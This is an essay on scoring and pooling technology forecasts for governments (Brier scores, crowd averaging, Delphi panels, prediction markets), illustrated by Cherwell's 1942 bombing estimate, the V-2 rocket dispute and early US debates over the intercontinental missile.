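# How Governments Weigh Individual Technology Forecasters Against Pooled Expert Judgment

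## How governments get technology forecasts, and how a forecast is scored

Governments commit money and people to new technologies years before anyone can tell how the technologies will turn out. A defence ministry must decide whether to build a rocket that nobody has flown, and a research council must decide whether to fund a young field for another decade. These decisions rest on technology forecasts, which are claims about what a device or method will be able to do and by when.

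An official who needs a forecast can turn to an individual adviser (popularly, a "technology prophet"), whose forecasts carry weight with a government because of reputation, office or access. She can also convene an expert panel, a group of specialists who have to agree on a report, which may or may not state probabilities. Or she can ask for pooled judgment, a forecast that combines several people's separate judgments by averaging, discussion, repeated survey or a market. A pooled forecast is often just a number, such as a 30% chance that the rocket flies within five years.

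Officials sometimes want an explanation rather than a number. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the forecaster Michael Story on British policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Story said that Dominic Cummings, who had been the prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of what was going on among the most useful things he received, because they helped people in government think about their options. Someone who meets with officials in person can give such explanations and answer follow-up questions.

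Who picks the advisers varies with the channel.

| Channel | Who chooses the advisers | What reaches the official |
|---|---|---|
| Personal adviser | The minister or head of government, often from acquaintance | Conversation and short notes, seldom with a probability |
| Commissioned review | The department or research council that pays for it | A signed report |
| Standing committee | The department, which appoints members for a term | Agreed advice, sometimes with a dissent |
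| Expert survey | The organisers, who draw up the list of experts | A middle estimate and the range around it |
| Forecasting tournament | Forecasters enter themselves, and their scores then show whom to heed | A probability for each question, with a track record |

Only the tournament routinely selects people for their past accuracy. According to IFP, publications and institutional affiliation serve much the same purpose for experts as a public track record does for forecasters. Norman Dalkey, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, which then did much of its work for the US Air Force, was more critical of what decision-makers value in their advisers, suggesting in a footnote to *The Delphi Method* (1969) that "Wisdom is opinion with charisma."

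### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Comparing an adviser with a pool of forecasters requires scoring both on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not.

The Brier score measures both in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

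Suppose a ministry asks two advisers about ten projects, six of which succeed. The first adviser gives every project a 95% chance of success. Each success adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to his total, and each failure adds 0.95², or 0.9025, so his average score is (6 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.3625. The second gives every project a 60% chance and scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first adviser did worse than if he had said 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

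The dull adviser has perfect calibration and no resolution at all, which makes her useless to a minister who has to choose among the ten projects. Now add a colleague who gave 80% to five projects, of which four succeeded, and 40% to the other five, of which two did. She is just as well calibrated, and she scores 0.20. The arithmetic behind all three scores is the same:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

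Uncertainty depends only on the events, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The confident adviser's miscalibration adds (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225 to that. The colleague's resolution subtracts 0.2² = 0.04, because each of her two groups of projects succeeded at a rate 0.2 away from the overall 0.6.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the measure for rain forecasts. His worry, set out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), was that forecasters would play to the marking scheme and stop reporting what they believed. Under his score that does not pay. An adviser who privately thinks 60% expects 0.24 if he says 60%, and any other figure raises the score he should expect. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The temptation was evident even among meteorologists: in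 a run of 85 rain forecasts that Brier checked, rain fell no more than half the time when the stated chance was 80% or higher. (His original version counts both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and its values are double the modern ones.)

### Why pooling helps, and where it stops helping

The stock example of pooled judgment is a contest to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, which the English statistician Francis Galton analysed in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to enter. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the original worksheets to correct slips in Galton's published figures. The middle of the 787 usable guesses was 1,208 lb, and the average was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's actual dressed weight.

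No luck is needed for part of this result. For any set of numerical forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. To see why, split each person's error into two pieces: the gap between that person and the group average, and the gap between the group average and the truth. Square the sum and average over everyone. The cross-terms vanish, because gaps from an average always add up to zero, and the identity is what remains.

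If three experts forecast that a technology will need 10, 20 and 60 months and it needs 25, their average forecast is 30, which has a squared error of 25. The experts' own squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The spread of their forecasts, measured as squared distances from 30, is 400, 100 and 900, which averages 466.7. The squared error of the average forecast always equals the experts' mean squared error minus the mean spread, here 491.7 − 466.7 = 25. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never worse than the mean of its members' squared errors. The same holds for probabilities on a yes/no question, with the truth set at 1 or 0, so an averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the mean of its members' scores.

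That guarantee applies only to the typical member. In the example, the expert who said 20 was also off by exactly 5, and he would easily have beaten the average if the true figure had been 21. Even at Plymouth, one entrant guessed 1,197 lb and tied with the crowd. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average beat every individual in fewer than 2% of cases and most individuals in fewer than 70%. In one case, about 85% of the forecasters did better than the average. Errors were also larger where the economists disagreed more. The identity is therefore not a reason to encourage disagreement for its own sake, because wilder guesses increase the average squared error as well as the spread.

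That favours the individual adviser only if the official can tell beforehand who the good one is. Counting wins also ignores the size of the errors. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues compared expected squared errors and concluded that a weighted average is almost always preferable to the single best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. Dalkey had similarly argued that when an official cannot tell experts apart, taking the middle answer is at least as good as picking one of them at random, though he conceded that small advisory groups are "probably never selected at random". A government that picks its adviser is assuming that its choice is much better than random, and how risky that assumption is depends on what evidence it has about the adviser's past forecasts.

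Averaging does not cancel an error that all members share. If the three experts had all relied on the same optimistic supplier, and this had lowered each forecast by 15 months, the average would also be 15 months lower and the spread would still be 466.7. The mix of people therefore matters as well as the number. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this effect in AI models' forecasts on 113 yes/no questions. Removing either of two strong models from the best team of five forecasts barely hurt its performance, since the others made much the same predictions. Removing Grok 4, only the third-best model on its own, hurt performance the most, because its predictions were less correlated with the rest. Davis-Stober and colleagues reach the same conclusion for people, finding that the best judge to add to a group is one who differs as much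 as possible from those already in it.

Whoever pools the answers has to choose between the average and the median (the middle answer). A few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds would have badly distorted Galton's average but left his median where it was. Pooled answers to related questions can also contradict each other. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the case of three economists who estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and total output. Each economist's own figures multiply correctly. But the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total output of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Even if no one on the panel made a mistake, an official who receives pooled estimates of a project's cost per unit, number of units and total budget could face the same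 inconsistency, which a single adviser at least has the chance to avoid.

### Delphi surveys, tournaments and prediction markets

The Delphi method, which RAND developed around 1950, is a survey of experts in several rounds. The organisers send the same questionnaire to a hand-picked panel, whose members answer anonymously and often give reasons. The organisers then report the group's answers back, and each member confirms or revises their own. The rounds stop when answers settle, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a number fixed in advance, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). Dalkey's case for the design was that in meetings, whoever talks most sways the group, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people bend towards the majority. Answers do converge, mostly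 between the first round and the second, as Dalkey noted in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. Convergence alone does not show that the pooled answer has become more accurate. If every member moved halfway towards the group's average, the average would not change. The pooled answer improves only if the people who are further from the truth move more, and whether they do was disputed early on. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, called the conventional method unreliable.

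In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that will be settled by a set date, and the organisers score them on accuracy. An outsider must be able to settle each question without argument. Aitchison and colleagues give a typical example from a 2025 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked whether the chat company Discord would announce before July 1 that it was planning to sell shares to the public. It did not. Participants can usually revise their forecasts as news comes in. After enough questions, the organisers know who is accurate, and they can give those people's forecasts more weight or invite the best to join a select group. Superforecasters are people selected in this way, for the best scores in earlier tournaments. IFP sees an advantage in these scores, because an official can look up the best forecaster but may be unable to find the best expert,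 even if that expert is better than most forecasters.

A prediction market trades contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 70 cents, the market's pooled probability is roughly 70%. A trader who believes the true chance is 80% expects to gain ten cents by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up; a trader who believes it is 60% sells. If someone tries to push the price to a false level, others can profit by betting the other way, provided that enough money is in the market. IFP's conditions are that a market be large, liquid, legal and accessible, and without them it may do no better than a simpler way of pooling. Payoffs also affect what people choose to study. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) describes a computer simulation in which some artificial forecasters received a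 flat reward for being right and others received a share of a pot split only among the correct ones. Sharing the pot made it worthwhile to study what others neglected. The groups became the most accurate when their members could not copy one another, although the individuals in them were the least accurate, and copying made the groups less accurate. That result raises a concern about Delphi, where each member sees the others' answers by design.

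### Why technology forecasts are hard to score

Scoring a forecast requires a stated probability, a clear event and a date, and advice to governments on technology often lacks at least one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, told a conference in June 2026 that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04, so the phrase covers both a poor forecast and a good one, and its author can choose afterwards which was meant. Eminent people also have little to gain from precision, since they lose status if their number is wrong. "The best they can do is tie," Tetlock said, according to Harvard Kennedy School's report of the session (2026). Expert panels can be vague for another reason, which is that members who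 disagree about a probability can often agree on an imprecise phrase.

A tournament question may close within weeks, but a decision about a weapon or a research field may take twenty years to prove right or wrong, and by then the adviser and the minister will have left their posts. Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. In the economists' forecasts that Reia and Fontanari studied, estimates for the current quarter were on average about three times as accurate as estimates for a year ahead. A good record on short questions is therefore only indirect evidence about long ones. Nobody can compute calibration for a person who makes one big forecast in a career. If that person's 95% forecast fails, it may have been foolish, or it may have been the one miss in twenty that a well-calibrated forecaster should expect.

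Governments act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome. If a reviewer reports that a technology is going nowhere and the government cancels the grants, progress will probably slow, and the reviewer will look right. If an adviser warns that a rival state is about to succeed, the money that follows may bring about a breakthrough that would otherwise have come much later. Forecasters may also have a stake in the answer. IFP notes that departments which fund science can have reasons to be optimistic about the projects they back. One partial remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one for the case where the programme gets its money and one for the case where it does not. Only one of the two cases will happen, so only one of the forecasts can be scored.

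## Churchill's scientific adviser and the 1942 bombing estimate

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a memorandum forecasting what British bombers could do to German cities by the middle of 1943. The forecast was easier to check than most that individuals give governments, because Cherwell gave a figure for nearly every step of his reasoning. Other scientists could substitute their own figures and get a different answer, and investigators could compare his forecast with the actual damage after the war.

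### Access to the prime minister

Cherwell was called Frederick Lindemann before his peerage, and many accounts use that name. He was professor of physics at Oxford when he met Churchill in 1921. Langworth, who defends him in the essay *Frederick Lindemann*, credits him with a knack for explaining complicated theories in terms anyone could understand. Cherwell visited Churchill's country house more than 100 times between 1925 and 1939. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, he made Cherwell the government's leading scientific adviser. For the rest of the war the two met almost every day, and Cherwell wrote to Churchill about once a day on average. He also ran a statistical office that reported to Churchill and checked the regular ministries' figures.

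Henry Tizard, a chemist, had no such route. He had led the committee that backed radar in the 1930s, and he and Cherwell, once friends, fell out over it. According to *The Policy Clash* (Snow, 1961), Tizard wanted top priority for radar, while Cherwell pressed for infra-red detection and aerial mines. The committee's members dissolved it and re-formed it without Cherwell. Churchill's arrival in 1940 reversed their positions, and Tizard lost his place. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the Navy, was a step further away because he answered to the Admiralty.

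Cherwell used his position to check what the armed forces were telling the prime minister. In 1941 he had an assistant, David Bensusan-Butt, compare 633 photographs taken from night bombers with the crews' claims. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten. Senior RAF commanders called the statistics faulty, but post-war studies confirmed that the bombing had been inaccurate. They found that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

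### The arithmetic of the memorandum

The Butt report left Bomber Command exposed. By early 1942 the Navy wanted its aircraft for the war at sea, and MPs were asking in public what the bombing had achieved. Cherwell's memorandum was an answer to them. Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Crisis of Strategic Bombing*, part of the official history of the air offensive, print it in full. The calculation goes like this:

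1. One ton of bombs on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless, judging by German raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere.
2. A bomber carries about 3 tons and flies about 14 missions before it is lost, so it drops roughly 40 tons in its lifetime.
3. Britain will build about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943, and 10,000 × 40 = 400,000 tons.
4. If half of that falls on built-up areas, they receive 200,000 tons.
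5. At 100 to 200 people per ton, that makes 20 to 40 million people homeless.

Cherwell did not calculate the total number of people his figures would make homeless. He concluded that most of the 22 million Germans living in the 58 towns of more than 100,000 inhabitants, about a third of the population, would lose their homes. At the top of his range, the bombs would make 40 million people homeless in towns that held 22 million. He had assumed that every ton would do as much damage as the first, although later bombs would fall on streets already in ruins. Webster and Frankland list this assumption among the memorandum's fallacies.

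He also wrote that the towns "should be easy to find and hit" with modern equipment, seven months after his assistant had shown how badly crews were missing their targets. He had some reason for hope because a radio navigation aid called Gee was coming into service and a whole town is a bigger target than a factory. Archibald Sinclair, the minister for the air force, and Charles Portal, its chief, found the calculations "simple, clear and convincing". They added that four conditions had to be met: the factories had to deliver the bombers, the bombers had to last 13 or 14 missions, half the bombs had to find their targets, and the force had to be kept from other work.

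Tizard replied on 20 April that the first three would not happen. The production programme provided 8,115 bombers after Coastal Command had taken its share, and experience suggested that factories would meet about 85% of it, so he put the number at 7,000. He also rejected the 14 missions, because if every aircraft flew 14 and was then lost, Britain would end the period with no more bombers than it had at the start, and he considered such a plan unthinkable. These two corrections halved the tonnage. He also thought it unsafe to count on more than 25% of the bombs reaching built-up areas, because Gee had a limited range and he did not expect newer radar aids before April 1943.

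Blackett judged Cherwell's estimate about six times too high. The table applies Cherwell's method to each set of figures, keeping his assumption that each ton of bombs would make 100 to 200 people homeless.

| Version | Tons carried | Share on built-up areas | Tons on built-up areas | People made homeless | Share of the 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherwell | 400,000 | 50% | 200,000 | 20–40 million | 91% to over 100% |
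| Cherwell's method with 7,000 bombers and 25% on target | 280,000 | 25% | 70,000 | 7–14 million | 32–64% |
| Tizard's full correction | 200,000 | 25% | 50,000 | 5–10 million | 23–45% |
| Cherwell's result divided by Blackett's six | – | – | – | 3.3–6.7 million | 15–30% |

None of Tizard's changes is drastic. He cut the number of bombers by 30%, the tonnage per bomber by a little under 30% and the accuracy by half. But the inputs multiply, and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 is about a quarter. (Popular accounts such as Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* give his verdict as "five times too high", which is not far off.)

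Cherwell barely defended the numbers. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save Churchill "the trouble of making arithmetical calculations", and that even on Tizard's figures the effects would be catastrophic. Tizard had not denied this, but he argued that a catastrophe for the Germans might still not decide the war, and that Britain might meanwhile lose it in other ways, above all at sea. "I don't disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy," he wrote to Sinclair, but he thought it would be decisive only with a front line of 4,000 aircraft and 1,000 new heavy bombers a month. Britain could not reach that in 1942 or for some time after. In his letter to Tizard of 30 April 1942, Sinclair conceded the point about scale but held that a smaller offensive could still contribute alongside other operations.

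Tizard argued that, with so much at stake, the plan needed a very high probability of success, not just a chance of it. Neither he nor Cherwell gave a numerical probability, so their forecasts cannot be given Brier scores. However, Tizard's claim that the bombing could not be decisive by the middle of 1943 can be checked, and it was correct.

Inside the Air Ministry the estimate met less resistance. Three days after the memorandum, J.W. Baker wrote a minute to Norman Bottomley (1942) comparing Cherwell's tonnage with that of Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander. The differences were slight, and Baker agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. This agreement was weak evidence for the estimate because the Air Staff had been working from the same material as Cherwell, and estimates that share data tend to share errors. In September 1941 Air Staff planners had extrapolated from the damage to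 British cities and concluded that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns.

### What the Hull and Birmingham survey found

Cherwell also forecast the effect of homelessness on morale. He wrote that losing a house damages morale more than losing friends or even relatives, that Hull had shown signs of strain when only a tenth of its houses were destroyed, and that ten times as much harm would surely break the German spirit. He offered no calculation for this part of the forecast.

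Cherwell relied on evidence from a survey of two cities led by the scientists J.D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman. They had answered his questions before he wrote his memorandum, but they issued their report on 8 April, nine days after it. Churchill sent the memorandum to the Cabinet's Defence Committee on 9 April. Bernal and Zuckerman had found that the raids made people anxious but did not lead to widespread antisocial behaviour or measurably harm people's health in either city.

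Cherwell may have known this and drawn a different lesson from it. According to Bernal's letter to *The Times* (1961), Cherwell reasoned that because bombing had not much affected morale and production in Birmingham, German cities would need much heavier bombing. He could have been right, since a population might bear one level of damage and collapse at ten times that level. But nobody had observed such a collapse, and evidence that people in Birmingham had held up is poor support for "little doubt" that Germans would break. Cherwell's wording did not show Churchill how weak the evidence for this claim was. In later experiments, people have tended to favour advisers who sound sure.

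### One judge's opinion

The scientists and the services disagreed, so on 16 April Churchill had his officials invite a single outsider, John Singleton, to settle the matter. The idea seems to have been Portal's. Singleton was a High Court judge who had already run an inquiry into the strength of the German air force. He had to estimate what results Britain could expect from bombing Germany as hard as possible for 6, 12 and 18 months.

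His report of 20 May did not answer the question. He could not establish how much production the German raids of 1940–41 had cost Britain, or whether they had seriously hurt morale, so he could not use Britain's experience to judge the likely effect on Germany. He saw "every reason to hope for good results" from sustained bombing, but did not think it could win the war alone. He thought much depended on the Russians, and doubted that Germany could withstand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if they held it on land.

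The wording of Singleton's report suited both sides. The head of the Navy, Dudley Pound, soon used the report in his case for sending bombers to sea, and Portal replied that it proved nothing because it reached no conclusions. Webster and Frankland credit it only with showing that research and argument could not decide the question. Singleton's one testable opinion turned out badly. The Russians held, but Germany fought on for nearly three years after his report, under far heavier bombing than anyone had managed in 1942. In his defence, he had attached so many conditions to the opinion that a reader could hardly have acted on it.

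Events did more than the judge to settle the dispute. On 30 May Bomber Command called on its training crews to help send 1,000 aircraft to Cologne, where photographs showed heavy damage to about a third of the city. Churchill never accepted that bombing alone could win the war, but in September he ordered an increase from 32 squadrons to 50 by the end of the year, and got 44. The Navy kept some of the aircraft that Bomber Command wanted back.

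### What the bombs did

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of investigators who followed the armies into Germany, published its summary report in September 1945. Allied air forces had dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, roughly half of them on Germany. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged 3.6 million German homes, about a fifth of the total, and left 7.5 million people homeless.

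Cherwell had forecast about three times as many homeless from a fraction of the tonnage, and by mid-1943. Two-thirds of the bombs fell in the last year of the war. As a crude comparison, 7.5 million people divided by 1.35 million tons is between five and six per ton dropped on Germany. The memorandum's figure was 50 to 100 once half the bombs had missed, roughly 9 to 18 times too high. The comparison is unfair to Cherwell, because crews aimed many of the later bombs at railways, oil plants and troops, and some fell on towns already in ruins. By the same measure, Tizard's version was between four and nine times too high. He corrected the inputs he knew about, from aircraft production and navigation, but kept the figure of 100 to 200 people per ton that both men had taken from Hull and Birmingham.

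The American investigators found that Germans lost confidence in victory and in their leaders but kept working efficiently as long as they had the means. Cherwell had expected their morale to break. The investigators still judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe, and gave much of the credit to attacks on oil and transport. Blackett later drew on the survey to argue that bombing had achieved little, and Torrey, who had helped write part of it, protested in *Physics Today* that it could support quite different conclusions. When Blackett pointed out that German aircraft production had kept rising, Cherwell replied that bombing had forced the Germans to switch from bombers to fighters, and that a bomber took five times as many hours of work to build.

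### The rocket he took for a hoax

In 1943 Cherwell was involved in another forecasting dispute, this time as the sceptic. Agents and prisoners of war had reported that Germany was testing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Churchill's government put the junior minister Duncan Sandys in charge of investigating, and he consulted a range of experts. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence, gives their estimates and the true figures.

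| Date of estimate | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|
| April 1943 (Army paper) | about 9.5 tons | about 1.25 tons |
| May 1943 (Sandys) | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| June 1943 (Sandys) | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| The actual V-2 | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

The estimates got worse as evidence came in. The experts mostly assumed a solid fuel, cordite, but the Germans were burning alcohol with liquid oxygen. One prisoner had correctly said that the fuel was alcohol, but the investigators had no reason to trust him over other prisoners, some of whom had made far-fetched claims.

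On 29 June, Cherwell told the Defence Committee that he found it hard to believe the Germans would put their effort into such an unwieldy rocket. He suspected an elaborate hoax to cover some real weapon, possibly a flying bomb. Sandys answered that nobody would stage a hoax that invited an attack on such a valuable station. Churchill then asked R.V. Jones, the Air Ministry's scientific intelligence officer, who agreed with Sandys that the rocket existed. The committee backed them, and on the night of 17 August Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft to bomb Peenemünde, where the Germans had planned to assemble some of their rockets. After the raid they moved assembly underground.

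Cherwell was right that a 60-ton rocket made no sense and that the Germans were also building a flying bomb, but he was wrong about the only thing the committee had to decide, which was whether there was a rocket worth attacking. Sandys and his experts made the better recommendation, although they overestimated the rocket's size by a factor of about five or more, which led officials to plan for far heavier casualties than the real weapon could cause.

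### Snow's parable and the replies to it

Most people who know this story know it from C.P. Snow, a novelist who had helped allocate scientists to war work. In lectures at Harvard in 1960, published as *Science and Government*, he presented the quarrel between Tizard and Cherwell as a parable about secret decisions. He declared an interest at the start, called Tizard the best scientific mind to have studied war in his time, and drew on Tizard's private papers (Snow 1960, *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*).

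Some of Snow's details do not match the documents. His book, as quoted on the site justquotes, says Cherwell's memorandum promised the destruction of half the houses in towns of more than 50,000 people. Cherwell had written about people made homeless in towns of more than 100,000. Snow also told his audience that the post-war bombing survey had found the estimates ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). In a 1961 letter to the Earl of Birkenhead, Cherwell's biographer, Zuckerman traced that figure to Blackett's memorial lecture for Tizard and noted that the American survey's report on housing contains nothing about it. The figure is within the range of the rough calculation above, but it came from Blackett, who had opposed Cherwell in 1942.

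The more serious objection is that Cherwell did not start the policy. The Air Staff had worked out its plan for bombing whole towns in late 1941, and a directive to Bomber Command followed on 14 February 1942. On the night of 28 March, two days before the memorandum, 234 aircraft burned much of Lübeck. Arthur Harris, the new head of Bomber Command, had chosen the port because it was easy to find and set on fire, according to the Government of Canada's official history. A reviewer in The Spectator (*Our Bombs on Random*) went further and called the area offensive the only alternative then to no bombing at all. Langworth adds that Cherwell himself had brought Tizard, Zuckerman and Bernal to Churchill's attention, which would be odd if he wanted to silence rivals, and that the real dispute was over how many bombers should go to the war against submarines. Langworth overstates one point when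 he says the War Cabinet approved the strategy in February 1942. Webster and Frankland show that ministers never formally ruled on the February plan, although the Defence Committee had accepted the principle of area bombing in 1941.

Snow was wrong to trace the policy to Cherwell, who only helped it survive, and he made too much of the arithmetic. Webster and Frankland think the figures persuaded only people who already believed in the policy. But they call Cherwell's intervention one of great importance, because it came when Bomber Command was in danger of losing its aircraft and because he had far more influence over Churchill than Tizard did.

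In an appendix to the book, Snow later accepted that Cherwell may have seen the value of radar from the start, but insisted that he had nearly wrecked it by putting his own gadgets first. *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports his main argument as "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again", even a wise one. "Overlord" is too strong for a man who lost the argument over the rocket, but the rocket and bombing disputes went through different channels. In June 1943 Cherwell, Sandys and Jones spoke about the rocket in the same room, and Churchill could question each of them. In April 1942 Cherwell's bombing memorandum went straight to Churchill, who passed it to the Defence Committee. Tizard sent his critique to Cherwell and to Sinclair, who had already endorsed the memorandum.

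## Vannevar Bush, the missile panels and the intercontinental rocket

Cherwell had doubted that the German V-2 rocket was real, but the Americans who captured V-2s in 1945 wanted to know how much further a similar rocket could go. The most eminent sceptic of what is now called the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the US government's wartime science agency. An ICBM fires its engines for a few minutes, coasts in an arc above the atmosphere, and falls on a target thousands of miles away.

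### Bush's forecast and his reasons

On 22 August 1945 Bush told officers planning the post-war forces that he doubted anyone could ever build a V-2-type rocket with a range of more than 1,000 miles. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket able to carry an atomic bomb to a chosen city was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". At the same hearings the chemist Harold Urey and the physicists Philip Morrison and Leo Szilard spoke favourably of missiles with atomic warheads. Nobody combined these opinions for the senators, and Bush held the highest office of the four.

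He gave his reasons in a 1949 book, *Modern Arms and Free Men*. As Gainor recounts in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), they concerned range, cost and aim. The V-2 carried about a ton of explosive 200 miles, which Bush thought was close to the limit for a single-stage rocket. Going further meant a smaller payload, a bigger rocket or several stages, all at great expense. He did not mention better fuels than the V-2's alcohol, such as the kerosene that Atlas, the first American ICBM, would burn. He also argued that even if the V-2 had destroyed a square mile of London, it would have cost the Germans far more than rebuilding would have cost the British. And while atomic bombs were scarce, he wrote, "one does not trust them to a highly complex and possibly erratic carrier".

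The worry about aim was well founded. A V-2 fired 200 miles could be expected to land within about ten miles of its target, an error of 5 percent. With the same percentage error, a 3,000-mile rocket would miss by about 150 miles.

Bush also had a non-technical reason. According to his biographer G. Pascal Zachary, he feared that Americans saw "push-button war" as an easy way to avoid the cost and difficulty of fighting. Because his forecast agreed with his policy preference, a senator could not easily separate the two.

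On how laymen should handle such advice, Bush wrote that a successful politician needs above all to know whom he can trust, in a passage that Pry (2010) quotes in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*. Congress had paid for the atomic bomb, he argued, because its leaders trusted the secretary of war. By that test Bush was an excellent choice of adviser, since he had helped brief those same leaders on the bomb. But his record on the bomb was little evidence that he was right about rockets.

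### Von Kármán's reports

The Army Air Forces were getting different advice. In September 1944 their commander, Henry "Hap" Arnold, met the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán in a car parked at the end of a runway at La Guardia Field in New York and asked him to forecast the future of air power. Gorn (1994), in *Prophecy Fulfilled*, describes a decade-long friendship between the two men. Arnold promised that von Kármán would answer only to him and asked for the "boldest predictions". Von Kármán recruited about three dozen scientists, engineers and officers, and took some of them to Germany to question their counterparts.

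Von Kármán issued his preliminary report, *Where We Stand*, on the same day that Bush spoke to the planners. It included a drawing of a "6000-Mile Rocket", much like a V-2, flying from the United States to Japan. He concluded from the German wind-tunnel tests and calculations that a transoceanic rocket could be built. He expected pilotless aircraft to take over some or all of the strategic bomber's work at ranges of 1,000 to 10,000 miles.

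The full study, *Toward New Horizons*, followed on 15 December 1945, twelve days after Bush's testimony. It had thirteen volumes, and its 25 authors each wrote on their own subjects. Hugh Dryden, who wrote on guided missiles, predicted that another war would probably open with large numbers of missiles launched from 1,000 to 6,000 miles away. He also listed the obstacles, including guidance, which was so difficult that he discussed using animals to steer.

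Von Kármán was right that a rocket could cross an ocean, and Bush was wrong. But von Kármán adopted the German engineers' plan to add wings, so that the missile could glide or fly through the air for much of its journey. The air force historian Ernest Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, found that the reports by von Kármán's group showed no urgency about wingless ballistic missiles, which the group placed a decade or two away. He concluded that the Air Force followed exactly the route they recommended when it developed two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho. Snark served for only about two years, from 1959 to 1961, and Navaho never entered service. Daso (1997), in *Architects of American Air Supremacy*, writes that post-war leaders supported von Kármán's detailed suggestions and built them into the new service. Their support both helped and hindered the ICBM, because he believed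 in intercontinental missiles but favoured winged ones.

### The 1947 cancellation

In 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the aircraft company Convair $1.4 million to study long-range missiles for a year, under the project number MX-774. Convair proposed a winged jet and a ballistic rocket. At the end of the year, the Bureau of the Budget cut the missile research budget from $29 million to $13 million. The winged jet was among the first projects cancelled. On 6 May 1947 Major General Benjamin Chidlaw ordered the ballistic rocket cancelled too, because it "does not promise any tangible results in the next 8 to 10 years".

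His staff gave two technical reasons. Alcohol fuel was too weak for the distance, and nobody knew what material would protect a warhead from the heat of falling back into the atmosphere. The following month the air staff ranked long-range surface-to-surface missiles fourth in priority, below missiles to help bombers get through enemy defences, short-range missiles and air defence. They assumed that for at least ten years only subsonic bombers could attack targets more than 1,000 miles away.

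Convair used its remaining money to launch three test rockets in 1948. None came close to the planned altitude of 100 miles, but the engineers tested three ideas later used in Atlas: the rocket's skin served as the wall of its fuel tanks, the engines swivelled to steer, and the warhead separated so that only it would need protection from the heat of re-entry.

Some in the service were less pessimistic than Chidlaw. In March 1947 Lieutenant General Ira Eaker had told a House subcommittee that the country could develop a 5,000-mile missile in five years if it made an effort equal to that for the atomic bomb, at $250 million a year. He still did not expect it to become the main weapon for about 15 years. His forecast was more useful than Bush's because he stated what the date depended on.

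### The calculation that changed the answer

In November 1947 an Air Force paper required that half of all missiles with a range of up to 5,000 nautical miles land within 1,500 feet of the aiming point. At full range that is an error of one part in 20,000, a thousand times smaller than the V-2's. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suspected that the 1,500-foot figure was based on the accuracy of bombers, but he found no evidence for this.

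The problem became easier in 1952, when H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, worked out that a warhead should have a blunt nose instead of a sharp one. A blunt nose pushes a shock wave ahead of it that carries much of the heat away. Two years earlier, according to Schwiebert, members of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had laughed Major General John Sessums out of the room when he pressed for a stronger ballistic missile programme, because they were sure that no available material would survive the heat of re-entry.

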